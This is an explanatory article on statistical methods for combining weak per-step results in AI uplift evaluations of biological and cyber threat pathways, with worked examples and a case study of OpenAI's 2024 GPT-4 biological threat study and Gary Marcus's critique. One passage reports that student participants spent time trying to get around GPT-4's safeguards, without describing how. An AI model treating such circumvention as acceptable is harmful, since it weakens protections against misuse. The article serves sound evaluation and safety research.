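# Combining weak evidence from the separate steps of a threat pathway in AI capability evaluations

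## What are evaluators trying to combine?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or of what people can do with its help. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run such tests. Some test whether a system would help somebody cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. These tasks take many steps, and evaluators often measure the system's contribution to each step separately. They can then find small gains at several steps but be unable to distinguish any single gain from chance.

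The final decision, though, concerns the whole project. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), gives a single rating for each of four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and cyber offence. Whoever assigns such a rating has to combine many partial results into one judgement, and different ways of combining them can give different answers from the same data.

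### Why evaluators split the work into steps

A threat pathway is the sequence of steps that an actor must complete to cause a given harm. In computer security, the usual version is the cyberattack chain, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as running from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI, divides the creation of a threat into six operational steps, from the first idea to the aftermath of an attack.

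The most obvious reason to measure these steps one at a time is that evaluators can't safely ask volunteers to build a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that approximate the capability of concern. A good proxy is easier to find for one step than for a whole attack.

Simulating a whole threat is also extremely resource intensive, and perhaps not feasible for every model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Even a trial that splits the work is expensive. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an organiser's account of one laboratory trial that directly addressed a single threat. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year of dedicated work.

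Long projects also fail most of the time. If a beginner has an even chance at each of five steps, about three beginners in a hundred will finish, and a study with 25 beginners in each group should expect less than one finisher in the group without AI. Since that leaves almost nothing to compare, measuring partial progress gives evaluators more to compare than counting finishers. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of this kind, and some favoured measuring by sub-task because it preserves information in long, complex tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends defining milestones in tests of AI agents, so that gradual improvement shows up where a pass-or-fail score would miss it.

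A separate step is also easier to score objectively. An assessor can check a sample or a file against a fixed criterion without knowing whether the person who produced it had access to AI. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, want evaluators to set thresholds that are convenient to measure and that experts can agree on at the design stage, to avoid disputes once the results are in.

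Evaluators seldom test every step. Gekker and colleagues advise them to pick capabilities that act as bottlenecks, cover the hardest part of the work, or would let an attacker operate at a much larger scale. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) follows the same logic, using estimates of the time, effort and knowledge that each phase of an attack requires. Testing only some steps saves effort, but experts can misjudge where the bottleneck lies. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a system that fails the chosen test may still help in ways that nobody evaluated. One of the experts in Paskov and colleagues made a similar point about whole pathways, saying that a study that finds no gain on one does not rule out gains on the others.

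### How a study measures help at one step

Uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with existing resources such as the internet. In a hypothetical study, a threat pathway has five steps, all of them necessary. Researchers randomly assign 25 people to a treatment arm, which can use the AI system and the internet, and 25 to a control arm, which can use only the internet. Everyone attempts every step, and anyone who fails a step gets fresh materials for the next one. At each step, the true success rate is 50% without AI and 60% with it.

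With random assignment, access to AI is the only systematic difference between the arms. The measured gain still depends on what the control arm may use. A gain over internet search differs from a gain over last year's AI system, so researchers have to state which one they measured.

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, here 60/50, or 1.2. Vaccaro and colleagues propose it as the main measure of harmful uplift, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across very different tasks. When half the control arm succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if everyone in the treatment arm succeeds. When nobody in the control arm succeeds and somebody in the treatment arm does, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability. They give a ratio of 5 or more as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety, but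 no single step in the invented study could reach that.

Now suppose the results come out in line with the true rates. Could a gain of ten percentage points at one step be luck? Researchers usually approach this with a p-value: the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if AI in fact made no difference. If it made none, both arms would share a success rate of about 55%, and the difference between them would vary from study to study with a standard error of

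√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/25 + 1/25)) ≈ 0.14.

The observed gain of 0.10 is about 0.71 standard errors, and roughly 24% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. So the p-value is about 0.24. It is one-sided, meaning that the calculation counts only gains; counting equally large losses as well would double it. (Half of 25 is not a whole number of people. A real study would record 12 or 13 successes in the control arm against 15 in the treatment arm, for a p-value of about 0.20 or 0.28.)

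By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below 0.05. This limits false positives, so that where AI makes no difference, about 5% of tests will wrongly indicate a gain. To reach significance at a step in the invented study, the treatment arm would have to beat the control arm by about 23 percentage points, or six people out of 25, which is more than twice the true gain.

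Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Here it is about 18% at each step. If a hundred teams ran the study, about 82 would find no significant gain at a given step, even though the gain is real. Raising the power to 80% would take about 300 people in each arm. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. If that effect were a gain of this size, each arm would need about 530 people.

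### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A p-value of 0.24 means that the data would be unremarkable if AI had no effect, but they would also be unremarkable under many other assumptions about its effect. A confidence interval shows the range of effects compatible with the data. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For one step of the invented study, the interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 37, or a risk ratio from about 0.72 to 1.99. Somebody who reports "no uplift" on this evidence overlooks that it is also compatible with a near doubling of the success rate.

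A claim of no meaningful effect needs its own evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. With the usual 5% error rate, the invented study could rule out only gains above about 33 points at a step, so an evaluator who considered a 15-point gain dangerous could not declare the step either safe or dangerous.

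The mistake is an old one, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to misinterpretations of this kind. Reporting confidence intervals seems to help somewhat. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers who see intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent, though many still overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

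Low power is common in this field. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size with two equal arms would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in the invented example. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked the power to obtain statistically significant results.

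How much this matters depends on which error does more harm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous system is worse than raising a false alarm, so safety studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. Gekker and colleagues agree that a missed capability can lead to risky decisions, but they add that overly strict evaluations needlessly restrict useful systems, and that people may stop trusting the evaluations by the time a real risk appears.

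### Five weak results and one larger one

Taken one at a time, the five steps of the invented study give five reports of no significant difference. But an attacker has to complete all of them. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the pathway is the product of the five success rates:

- without AI, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.1%
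- with AI, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 7.8%

The AI system multiplies the chance of success by about 2.5, and the study would probably miss the gain at any given step.

This does not justify multiplying any five non-significant gains and reporting the product. The true rates in the invented study are known, but a real evaluator has only estimates, each of which could be noise, and multiplying them compounds their errors along with the gains. Independence between steps is also a strong assumption, since people who do well at one step may well do better at the next.

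### Four questions that people confuse

"Did AI help?" can mean at least four things in a study of several steps, and each calls for a different method.

- Did AI help at one named step? An ordinary test or confidence interval for that step is enough, provided the evaluators chose the step before they saw the data.
- Did AI help at any step? Evaluators can test each step and correct for the number of tests, for instance with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by that number, or they can run one combined test of whether all the results together differ from no effect.
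- Did AI help on average across the steps? This calls for a pooled estimate, and under partial pooling evaluators estimate each step's effect partly from its own data and partly from the data of the other steps.
- Did AI help with the whole? Evaluators need either an end-to-end test, in which the outcome is completion of the whole workflow, or a conjunctive risk model, in which they multiply the chances of success along the chain.

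The answers can differ. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 50% to 90% at one of five steps, but lowers it from 50% to 40% at each of the other four because people follow bad advice. AI then helps at one step, but its average effect is zero and the chance of completing all five steps falls from 3.1% to 2.3%. Or suppose AI raises the rate from 50% to 60% at four steps, but nobody can complete the fifth with or without AI. AI then raises the success rate by an average of eight percentage points across the five steps, but the chance of completing the pathway stays at zero.

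The same ambiguity arises in real trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomised 153 beginners to work for eight weeks with or without AI on five laboratory tasks that together model one workflow. Assessors scored each task without knowing who had used AI, and no participant did the tasks as one continuous project. The researchers registered completion of three core tasks by the same person as their main outcome, which comes closest to measuring whether AI helps with the whole workflow. They also tested tasks individually, and later pooled all five to estimate an average effect. These analyses answer different questions, so quoting one as the trial's finding means choosing which question to answer.

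## How do standard tests treat several weak results?

When gains are small and spread over several steps, it matters a lot whether the evaluator corrects for the number of tests or runs one combined test. In the five-step example, an evaluator who applies a correction has about a one-in-four chance of finding any significant gain, while some combined tests of the same data reach or nearly reach significance.

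### Corrections

Suppose AI makes no difference at any step. With a significance threshold of α (alpha, usually 0.05), a test then has a probability of 1 − α of correctly finding nothing. If an evaluator runs k independent tests, the probability that every one of them finds nothing is (1 − α)^k. The probability of at least one false positive, known as the familywise error rate, is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k.

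If an evaluator tests a useless system at five steps, each at the 0.05 level, and raises the alarm whenever any step comes out significant, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. With 20 tests it is about 64%. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, a set of lecture notes for doctoral students, gives this as the basic reason for corrections, since without them anybody who runs enough tests will almost certainly "discover" something.

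The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, has a short proof. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of k tests has at most an α/k chance of a false positive, the sum is at most k × α/k, which is α. Nothing in this argument requires the tests to be independent, and that is a large part of the method's appeal. (OpenAI used it in a 2024 study of biological threats.)

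For five steps, the corrected threshold is 0.01. To reach it at a step in the five-step example, the AI arm would have to beat the control arm by about 33 percentage points, or nine people out of 25. Without the correction, six people would have been enough.

*Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons in the analysis and sample size* (Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of power. Marginal power is the probability of detecting a true effect on a given outcome, and disjunctive power is the probability of detecting at least one true effect among all the outcomes. In the five-step example, the Bonferroni correction cuts marginal power from about 18% to about 5%. If the steps are independent, it cuts disjunctive power from about 62% to 24%. With the correction, there is then about a 76% chance that no step is significant, even though AI helps at all five.

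Evaluators can make up for the power lost to the correction by recruiting more people. For 80% power at each step, they would need about 490 people in each arm with the correction, against about 300 without it. They have to plan for this at the design stage. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* points out that researchers who add a correction later lose power.

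Holm's procedure, from 1979, can find more significant results than Bonferroni while keeping the same limit on the chance of any false positive. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1), the one after that with α/(k − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose α is 0.05 and five steps have p-values of 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.24 and 0.40. Bonferroni counts only 0.008 as significant. Holm also counts 0.012, which is below its threshold of 0.0125, but stops at 0.03, which is above its threshold of 0.0167.

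The relaxed thresholds keep the same guarantee against false positives. Suppose AI has no effect at N of the k steps. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all N of their p-values are above 0.05/N. Before Holm's procedure could wrongly accept one of these steps, it could have accepted at most the k − N steps with real effects. The threshold at that point is therefore no higher than 0.05/N, so a step with a p-value above 0.05/N fails.

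Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni only after some step has passed the Bonferroni threshold. When every result is weak, it usually stops at the first comparison, so both methods have the same 76% chance of finding nothing.

The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how many steps the evaluators divide the pathway into. With ten steps, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.005, so measuring the same work in finer detail would make it harder to show a gain at any one part of it. This seems like a poor property for a safety evaluation, though the problem comes more from requiring significance at single steps than from the correction.

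### When does a set of tests need correcting?

Statisticians don't agree on this. Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that it depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. In disjunction testing, one significant result out of several is enough to support the claim. In conjunction testing, all the results must be significant. In individual testing, each result supports or fails to support its own separate claim. Rubin argues that only disjunction testing calls for a correction. Applied to the five-step example, with independent steps, his scheme looks like this:

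| Claim | Results required | Threshold at each step | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI helped at some step (disjunction) | at least one significant | 0.01 | 24% |
| AI helped at every step (conjunction) | all five significant | 0.05 | 0.02% |
| AI helped at step three (individual) | step three significant | 0.05 | 18% |

The disjunctive claim, that AI helps with at least one step, needs a correction because the evaluator has five chances to make it wrongly. The conjunctive claim, that AI helps with every step, doesn't need one because all five results must be significant. If AI fails to help with at least one step, that step has only a 5% chance of coming out significant by luck, so the chance that all five do is at most 5%.

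People disagree about whether running several tests makes any one result less reliable. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, gives the example of a researcher who compares men's and women's attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. The researcher ran one test of the claim about biology, and under the null hypothesis that test had a 5% chance of a false positive, whatever happened with the other subjects. Rubin accepts that running more tests makes it more likely that some claim in the paper is false, but he argues that it doesn't make the claim about biology any less reliable, even with millions of tests side by side.

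*Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* cites the position that a confirmatory study, meaning one that should settle a question, must control the familywise error rate for its main hypotheses. It also cites the opposing argument that nobody would correct if the same comparisons had come from separate trials. But the review notes, in favor of routine correction, that researchers usually publish the comparisons in one paper and interpret them relative to each other, as an evaluator does with the steps of a pathway.

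Jelle Goeman made a sharper reply in a 2022 review of Rubin's paper. He pointed out that the familywise error rate covers any mixture of true and false hypotheses, using a cartoon in which scientists test whether each of 20 colours of jelly bean causes acne and announce the one significant result. If no colour causes acne, the chance of a false positive is 64%. If two colours do, the chance of a false claim about at least one of the others is still 60%. Textbooks often give the 64% figure, and Goeman thinks this has misled people into believing that the familywise error rate concerns only the case where no colour causes acne.

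Goeman also accused Rubin of a logical inconsistency. Under Rubin's rules, an evaluator with an uncorrected p-value of 0.03 at step three may claim that AI helped at step three, but may not claim from the same result that AI helped at at least one step, because that claim is a disjunction and needs a correction. The vaguer claim then requires more evidence, even though it follows from the specific one. Goeman's objection seems logically right, though it doesn't show which error rate matters to the reader of an evaluation.

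In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) still argues that the familywise error rate applies to a single decision about the whole family of hypotheses, so it is irrelevant to a researcher who makes no claim about the family. He concedes that omitting null results from a report may bias the conclusions people draw from it.

Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose a different rule, under which researchers should correct if, and only if, they give some results more emphasis because their p-values are small. They argue that researchers can game Rubin's rule. A drug company could test three doses, find a significant effect only for the third, and avoid a correction by saying that it had asked three separate questions. Under their rule the company has to correct, because it wants to use the significant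 result to market the third dose. Researchers who report all the p-values with equal weight don't have to correct, but then they can't single out one hypothesis as supported.

This rule fits capability evaluations fairly well. An evaluator could report the five results in a table without correcting for multiple comparisons. A correction would be needed for a summary that names step three as the place where AI helps, or for a policy of adding safeguards whenever any step is significant. Rubin would agree about the policy, because a significant result at any one step is enough to trigger it.

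A correction controls false alarms but is still not good at finding weak effects, and in safety work a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm. In another review of Rubin's paper, Greenland (2022) sides with Rubin but could not find where Rubin had discussed options between conventional correction and none, such as hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together.

### "AI helped at every step" is the wrong hypothesis

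AI can make the pathway in the five-step example more dangerous without helping at every step. The actor must succeed at all five steps, but may manage some of them without AI. Suppose each step has a 50% success rate without AI, and AI raises the rate at one step to 90% and changes nothing at the other four. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the pathway nearly doubles, from 3.1% to 5.6%, even though the claim that AI helped at every step is false.

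A conjunctive test is reasonable for supporting a claim of benefit on every outcome, such as a drug company's claim that its product improves both memory and daily functioning. An evaluator could use one to support the claim that a system helps at every step of a workflow. But a non-significant result would provide very little evidence about whether the workflow has become easier.

The test is also extremely weak. Even when AI does help at every step, as in the five-step example, each test has a power of about 0.176, and the chance that five independent tests all succeed is

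0.176⁵ ≈ 0.0002.

With 25 people in each arm, only about one study in 6,000 would detect the real effect at every step. With 300 in each arm, enough for 80% power at any single step, the chance is only 33%, and raising it to 80% would take about 550 in each arm. Rubin acknowledges that conjunctive tests have low power and mentions a proposal to relax the threshold at each step, but the threshold would have to be relaxed a great deal to give a study with 25 people in each arm adequate power.

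### Combined tests

A combined test evaluates the hypothesis that AI has no effect at any step, called the global null hypothesis. Hemerik notes that such a test can be significant even when no individual result is, which makes it attractive for weak evidence. The methods below all use one-sided p-values, where a small value is always evidence that AI helped.

**Fisher's method** adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

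T = −2 × [ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_k)].

If AI has no effect, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then −2 ln(p) has a chi-squared distribution (a standard distribution for sums of squares) with two degrees of freedom, and T, the sum of these values over k independent tests, has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. When p = 0.24 at each of five steps, T is −10 × ln(0.24), or about 14.3. With ten degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 16% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.16.

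The product of the five p-values is not itself a p-value. A product of five numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly always small, and here it would typically be about 0.01 even if AI did nothing. The actual product, 0.24⁵ or about 0.0008, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Fisher's method also multiplies the p-values, but it corrects for how small the product would tend to be by chance.

**Stouffer's method** first converts each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the result exceeds zero, and then adds the z-scores:

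Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k.

The sum is divided by √k because its standard deviation is √k when the k z-scores are independent. A p-value of 0.24 corresponds to a z-score of 0.706. Five such z-scores add up to 3.53, and dividing by √5 gives 1.58, for a combined p-value of about 0.057.

**The sign test** uses only the direction of each result. If AI has no effect, each step is equally likely to favour either arm, leaving ties aside, so the probability that at least s of k independent steps favour AI is

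[C(k, s) + C(k, s + 1) + … + C(k, k)] / 2^k,

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of k. All five steps favour AI here, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. If one step had gone the other way, it would have been 6/32, or 0.19. Cinar (2025), in *Methods for Pooling P-Values from (Dependent) Tests*, documents a close relative that counts the significant steps instead. Two significant results out of five would give a combined p-value of 0.023, but the five-step example has none, and the method returns a p-value of 1.

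**A total score** skips the p-values altogether. The evaluator counts how many steps each participant passed and compares the average count between the two arms. Peter O'Brien proposed a version of this for clinical trials in 1984: rank all participants on each outcome, add up each person's ranks, and compare the sums. With pass-or-fail steps his method is equivalent to counting passes, since the ranks of those who pass and those who fail always differ by the same amount. In the five-step example the averages are 2.5 steps without AI and 3.0 with it. If the steps are independent, each person's total has a standard deviation of about 1.11, and the standard error of the difference is

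1.11 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.31.

The gain of 0.5 is about 1.59 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.056. This is almost the same as Stouffer's result because both methods add up the same gains.

The p-values in this example run from 0.031 to 0.16. The sign test gives the smallest because the gain is exactly the same at every step, which would be unusual in real data. If the study were repeated many times, the results would vary, and all five steps would favour AI only about 26% of the time, whereas Stouffer's method would reach significance about 48% of the time. An evaluator who looked at the data first could choose a method to get the answer they wanted, so evaluators need to name the combined test in advance, as they would a main outcome.

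The best method depends on how the effect is spread over the steps. The table compares the five-step example with a second invented set of results, in which one step has a p-value of 0.005 and the others have 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. The Bonferroni combined p-value is the smallest p-value multiplied by five, capped at 1.

| Method | Five equal gains | One large gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | 1 | 0.025 |
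| Fisher | 0.16 | 0.086 |
| Stouffer | 0.057 | 0.12 |
| Sign test | 0.031 | 0.50 |

This agrees with the general literature. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) quotes a rule of thumb that Stouffer's method gives a smaller combined p-value than Fisher's when the individual p-values are fairly similar. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) finds that Fisher's method is more sensitive to the smallest p-value, and shows that each method it compares is best in some setting. According to *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022), Fisher's method can have poor power when only some of the tests carry a real effect. Stouffer's method or a total score is the natural choice for a system that might help a little with every step, while Bonferroni or Holm would do better for one that might remove a single bottleneck.

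Using two-sided p-values can make the calculation misleading because they discard the direction of each effect. In the five-step example, each p-value would be 0.48, and Fisher's method would give a combined value of 0.69. The method would also count a step where AI worsened performance as evidence of an effect, even though the evaluation is looking for uplift.

Very hard steps cause the other problem. If nobody in either arm passes a step, an exact test gives a p-value of 1. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) shows that a single p-value of exactly 1 makes Stouffer's combined p-value 1, however strong the other results are. Fisher's method is still usable but loses power. With four steps at 0.24 and one at 1, it gives 0.33. A test on total scores works better here, because a step that nobody passes adds zero to everyone's total. With the same gains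 as before at the other four steps, its p-value is about 0.08.

### When the same people attempt every step

The calculations so far have assumed that the results at different steps are independent, but in the five-step example the same 50 people attempt every step. If the more skilful people end up in the AI arm by chance, that arm will tend to do better at every step, and all five results will tend to favour AI even if it had no effect. Treating the results as five separate pieces of evidence would then count the same chance difference in skill five times.

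Take a correlation of 0.3 between the results at any two steps. If half of people pass each step, this means that somebody who passes one step has a 65% chance of passing another, while somebody who fails it has a 35% chance. That doesn't seem extreme for laboratory or computer skills. The variance of the sum of k z-scores is then no longer k but

k + k(k − 1) × 0.3,

which for five steps is 11. The sum of 3.53 has to be divided by √11 instead of √5, which gives 1.06, and the combined p-value moves from 0.057 to about 0.14. An evaluator who ignored the correlation and used the ordinary formula would get a false positive about 13% of the time instead of 5%. If the correlation were perfect, the five steps would provide no more evidence than one, and the combined p-value would be 0.24 again.

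Fisher's method and the sign test also assume independence. Hemerik warns that positive dependence tends to make Fisher's method produce too many false positives. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests are correlated, but it becomes stricter than necessary because correlated tests offer fewer separate chances of a false positive.

Several methods adjust the combined tests for correlation between steps. *The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values* (Cinar and Viechtbauer) describes free software that includes Brown's method, which adapts Fisher's to dependent tests, and Strube's, which does the same for Stouffer's. With a correlation of 0.3, Brown's method raises the Fisher p-value from 0.16 to about 0.21. These adjustments need estimates of how strongly each pair of steps correlates. Five steps have ten pairs, and 25 people per arm is a small sample for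 estimating ten correlations.

The total score avoids this because it treats each participant, rather than each step, as one piece of evidence. When people who do well at one step tend to do well at others, more of them finish with very high or very low totals. The spread of the totals therefore already reflects the correlation, so an ordinary comparison of two averages accounts for it without a separate estimate. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the totals rises from about 1.11 to 1.65, the standard error rises to 0.47, and the same gain of half a step has a p-value of about 0.14. The comparison assumes that the participants are independent of each other, so it would fail if they worked in teams and the evaluator treated each member as a separate case.

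Another option is a permutation test. The evaluator keeps each person's five results together, which preserves any correlations between them, then shuffles at random which people count as having had AI and recomputes the combined statistic, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as favourable to AI as the real one. The test works with a total, Fisher's statistic or Stouffer's statistic. Recruiting different people for each step would avoid these correlations, but with 25 people per arm at every step it would take 250 people instead of 50.

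None of these corrections restores the power lost to correlation. In the five-step example, a correctly adjusted Stouffer test has about 28% power when the correlation is 0.3, compared with 48% when the steps are independent.

### What a significant combined result leaves open

If a combined test is significant, the evaluator can conclude that AI probably had some effect at one or more steps, but can't tell which ones. In a stricter method called closed testing, the evaluator names a step only if the combined test of every group containing that step is significant. With five steps, each step belongs to 16 groups, including one that contains only that step. A step with a p-value of 0.24 on its own test therefore can't be named, however strong the combined result is.

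A p-value depends on both the size of the gain and the number of participants, so studies with different gains can produce the same p-value. Suppose a second study had 100 people in each arm and found success rates of 55% with AI and 50% without it at every step. Stouffer's method would again give a combined p-value of about 0.057 if the steps were independent. But here AI would multiply the chance of completing the pathway by about 1.6, compared with 2.5 in the five-step example. A confidence interval for the average gain would at least show this difference, and evaluators who use a total score can calculate one from the same data.

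Tests can give strong evidence that AI helps at some steps even when it lowers the chance of completing the whole pathway or leaves it unchanged. The system described earlier raises success from 50% to 90% at one step and lowers it to 40% at the other four. If the data match those rates, Bonferroni gives a combined p-value of about 0.005, which is strong evidence that AI helped at some step, although the chance of completing all five has fallen. A total score shows no difference between the arms. If AI instead adds ten percentage points at four steps but nobody can pass the fifth, a study with 100 people in each arm and independent steps would give a total-score p-value of about 0.002, even though nobody can complete the pathway with or without AI.

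## Did OpenAI's 2024 study hide an effect by correcting for many tests?

The dispute over corrections in capability evaluations goes back to January 2024, when OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information for creating a biological threat. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports gains in accuracy on almost every task, but none were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. A footnote adds that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. OpenAI therefore didn't hide the effect, but its headline finding of "at most a mild uplift" was more reassuring than the data justified.

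### What the study measured

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Each group therefore had 25 people per arm, as in the five-step example.

Every participant attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Nobody did any laboratory work. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks, and participants did them in random order so that practice would not favour any one stage. The supervised sessions lasted up to five hours, and all but two people finished, typically in about three.

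The study used five outcome metrics. Graders who did not know whether a participant had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. The researchers also recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate each task's difficulty.

On the accuracy scale, a participant who missed a basic step earned nothing for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that somebody who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as somebody who found nothing. The rule is realistic, since an early failure would stop a real project too, but it may have hidden any help that GPT-4 gave with the later parts of a task.

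With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. OpenAI cautions that the gain in completeness may partly reflect the length of GPT-4's answers, since people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 didn't clearly change how long the tasks took or how difficult participants found them.

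The larger gain among experts is hard to interpret because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. Experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. Students had the standard version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. A rough automated check found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert ones. The students may have gained less because they knew less biology, because their version refused more often, or by chance.

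### Fifty tests and a footnote

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages, for each metric, task and group. Five metrics, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so a full Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.05/50, or 0.001. The report doesn't give the threshold that OpenAI used, and correcting for fewer tests would have made it looser. The last column of this table gives the smallest observed gain that would have been statistically significant, in standard deviations of the score.

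| Tests in the family | Number | Threshold | Gain needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total accuracy, both groups together | 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Total accuracy, each group separately | 2 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy at each task, each group | 10 | 0.005 | 0.76 |
| Every metric at every task, each group | 50 | 0.001 | 0.92 |

With 25 people per arm and a significance threshold of 0.001, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Without the correction, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations would be enough. OpenAI acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects, and says that cost, time and the danger of spreading hazardous information limited the number of participants.

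The footnote on total accuracy gives no p-value and doesn't identify the group it refers to, but it probably refers to the experts, or to both groups pooled. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant in a single test if the standard deviation of their average scores was below about 1.9 points, which is plausible on a scale from 1 to 10. The students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if their standard deviation was below about 0.5, which would require them to perform almost identically.

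OpenAI also criticises its own method in the study's discussion, noting that much of modern statistics aims to minimise false positives, whereas in evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". A false negative here would mean failing to notice that a model had become dangerous, which would defeat the purpose of an early warning. OpenAI still based its statement about significance on the corrected tests.

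### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, responded that OpenAI had run the wrong test. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, which was that access to a language model makes people more accurate. One t-test on the combined accuracy scores would have been enough, and judging by the footnote, the result would have been significant. Marcus thinks the mistake was probably inadvertent, but he calls the result the opposite of p-hacking, because a needless correction made a real finding look weak.

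Marcus is right that a single test of a total needs no correction if the researchers chose it in advance. But OpenAI's report names no main outcome chosen in advance, and Marcus picked his after reading the results. Accuracy is a natural choice, since the study's conclusion is about accuracy, but the verdict depends on which total the analyst prefers. OpenAI also tested another sensible total, the number of tasks that each person completed well enough to cause concern. When it counted the tasks on which each expert scored at least 7, or at least 8, the experts with GPT-4 did better and the effect sizes were moderately large, but the difference was not significant. This second total has less power because it reduces each score to a pass or a fail, which, as Marcus rightly says, throws information away.

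Some accounts of the dispute overstate what the footnote shows. Walsh, for example, wrote that the results would have been statistically significant without the correction. The footnote supports this only for total accuracy, not for GPT-4's effect on any particular task.

Marcus also used a rough version of the sign test. On all five tasks, OpenAI counted more experts scoring at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it. The chance of five coins all landing tails is only 1 in 32, so he wrote that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

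Coin flips are independent, however, and these five results came from the same 50 experts. Suppose GPT-4 has no effect and the differences at any two tasks have a correlation of 0.1. The chance that all five favour GPT-4 is then about 5% rather than 3%, and with a correlation of 0.3 it is about 10%. (These figures ignore ties. Ties are fairly common when few people reach the threshold, and allowing for them would bring the percentages down somewhat.)

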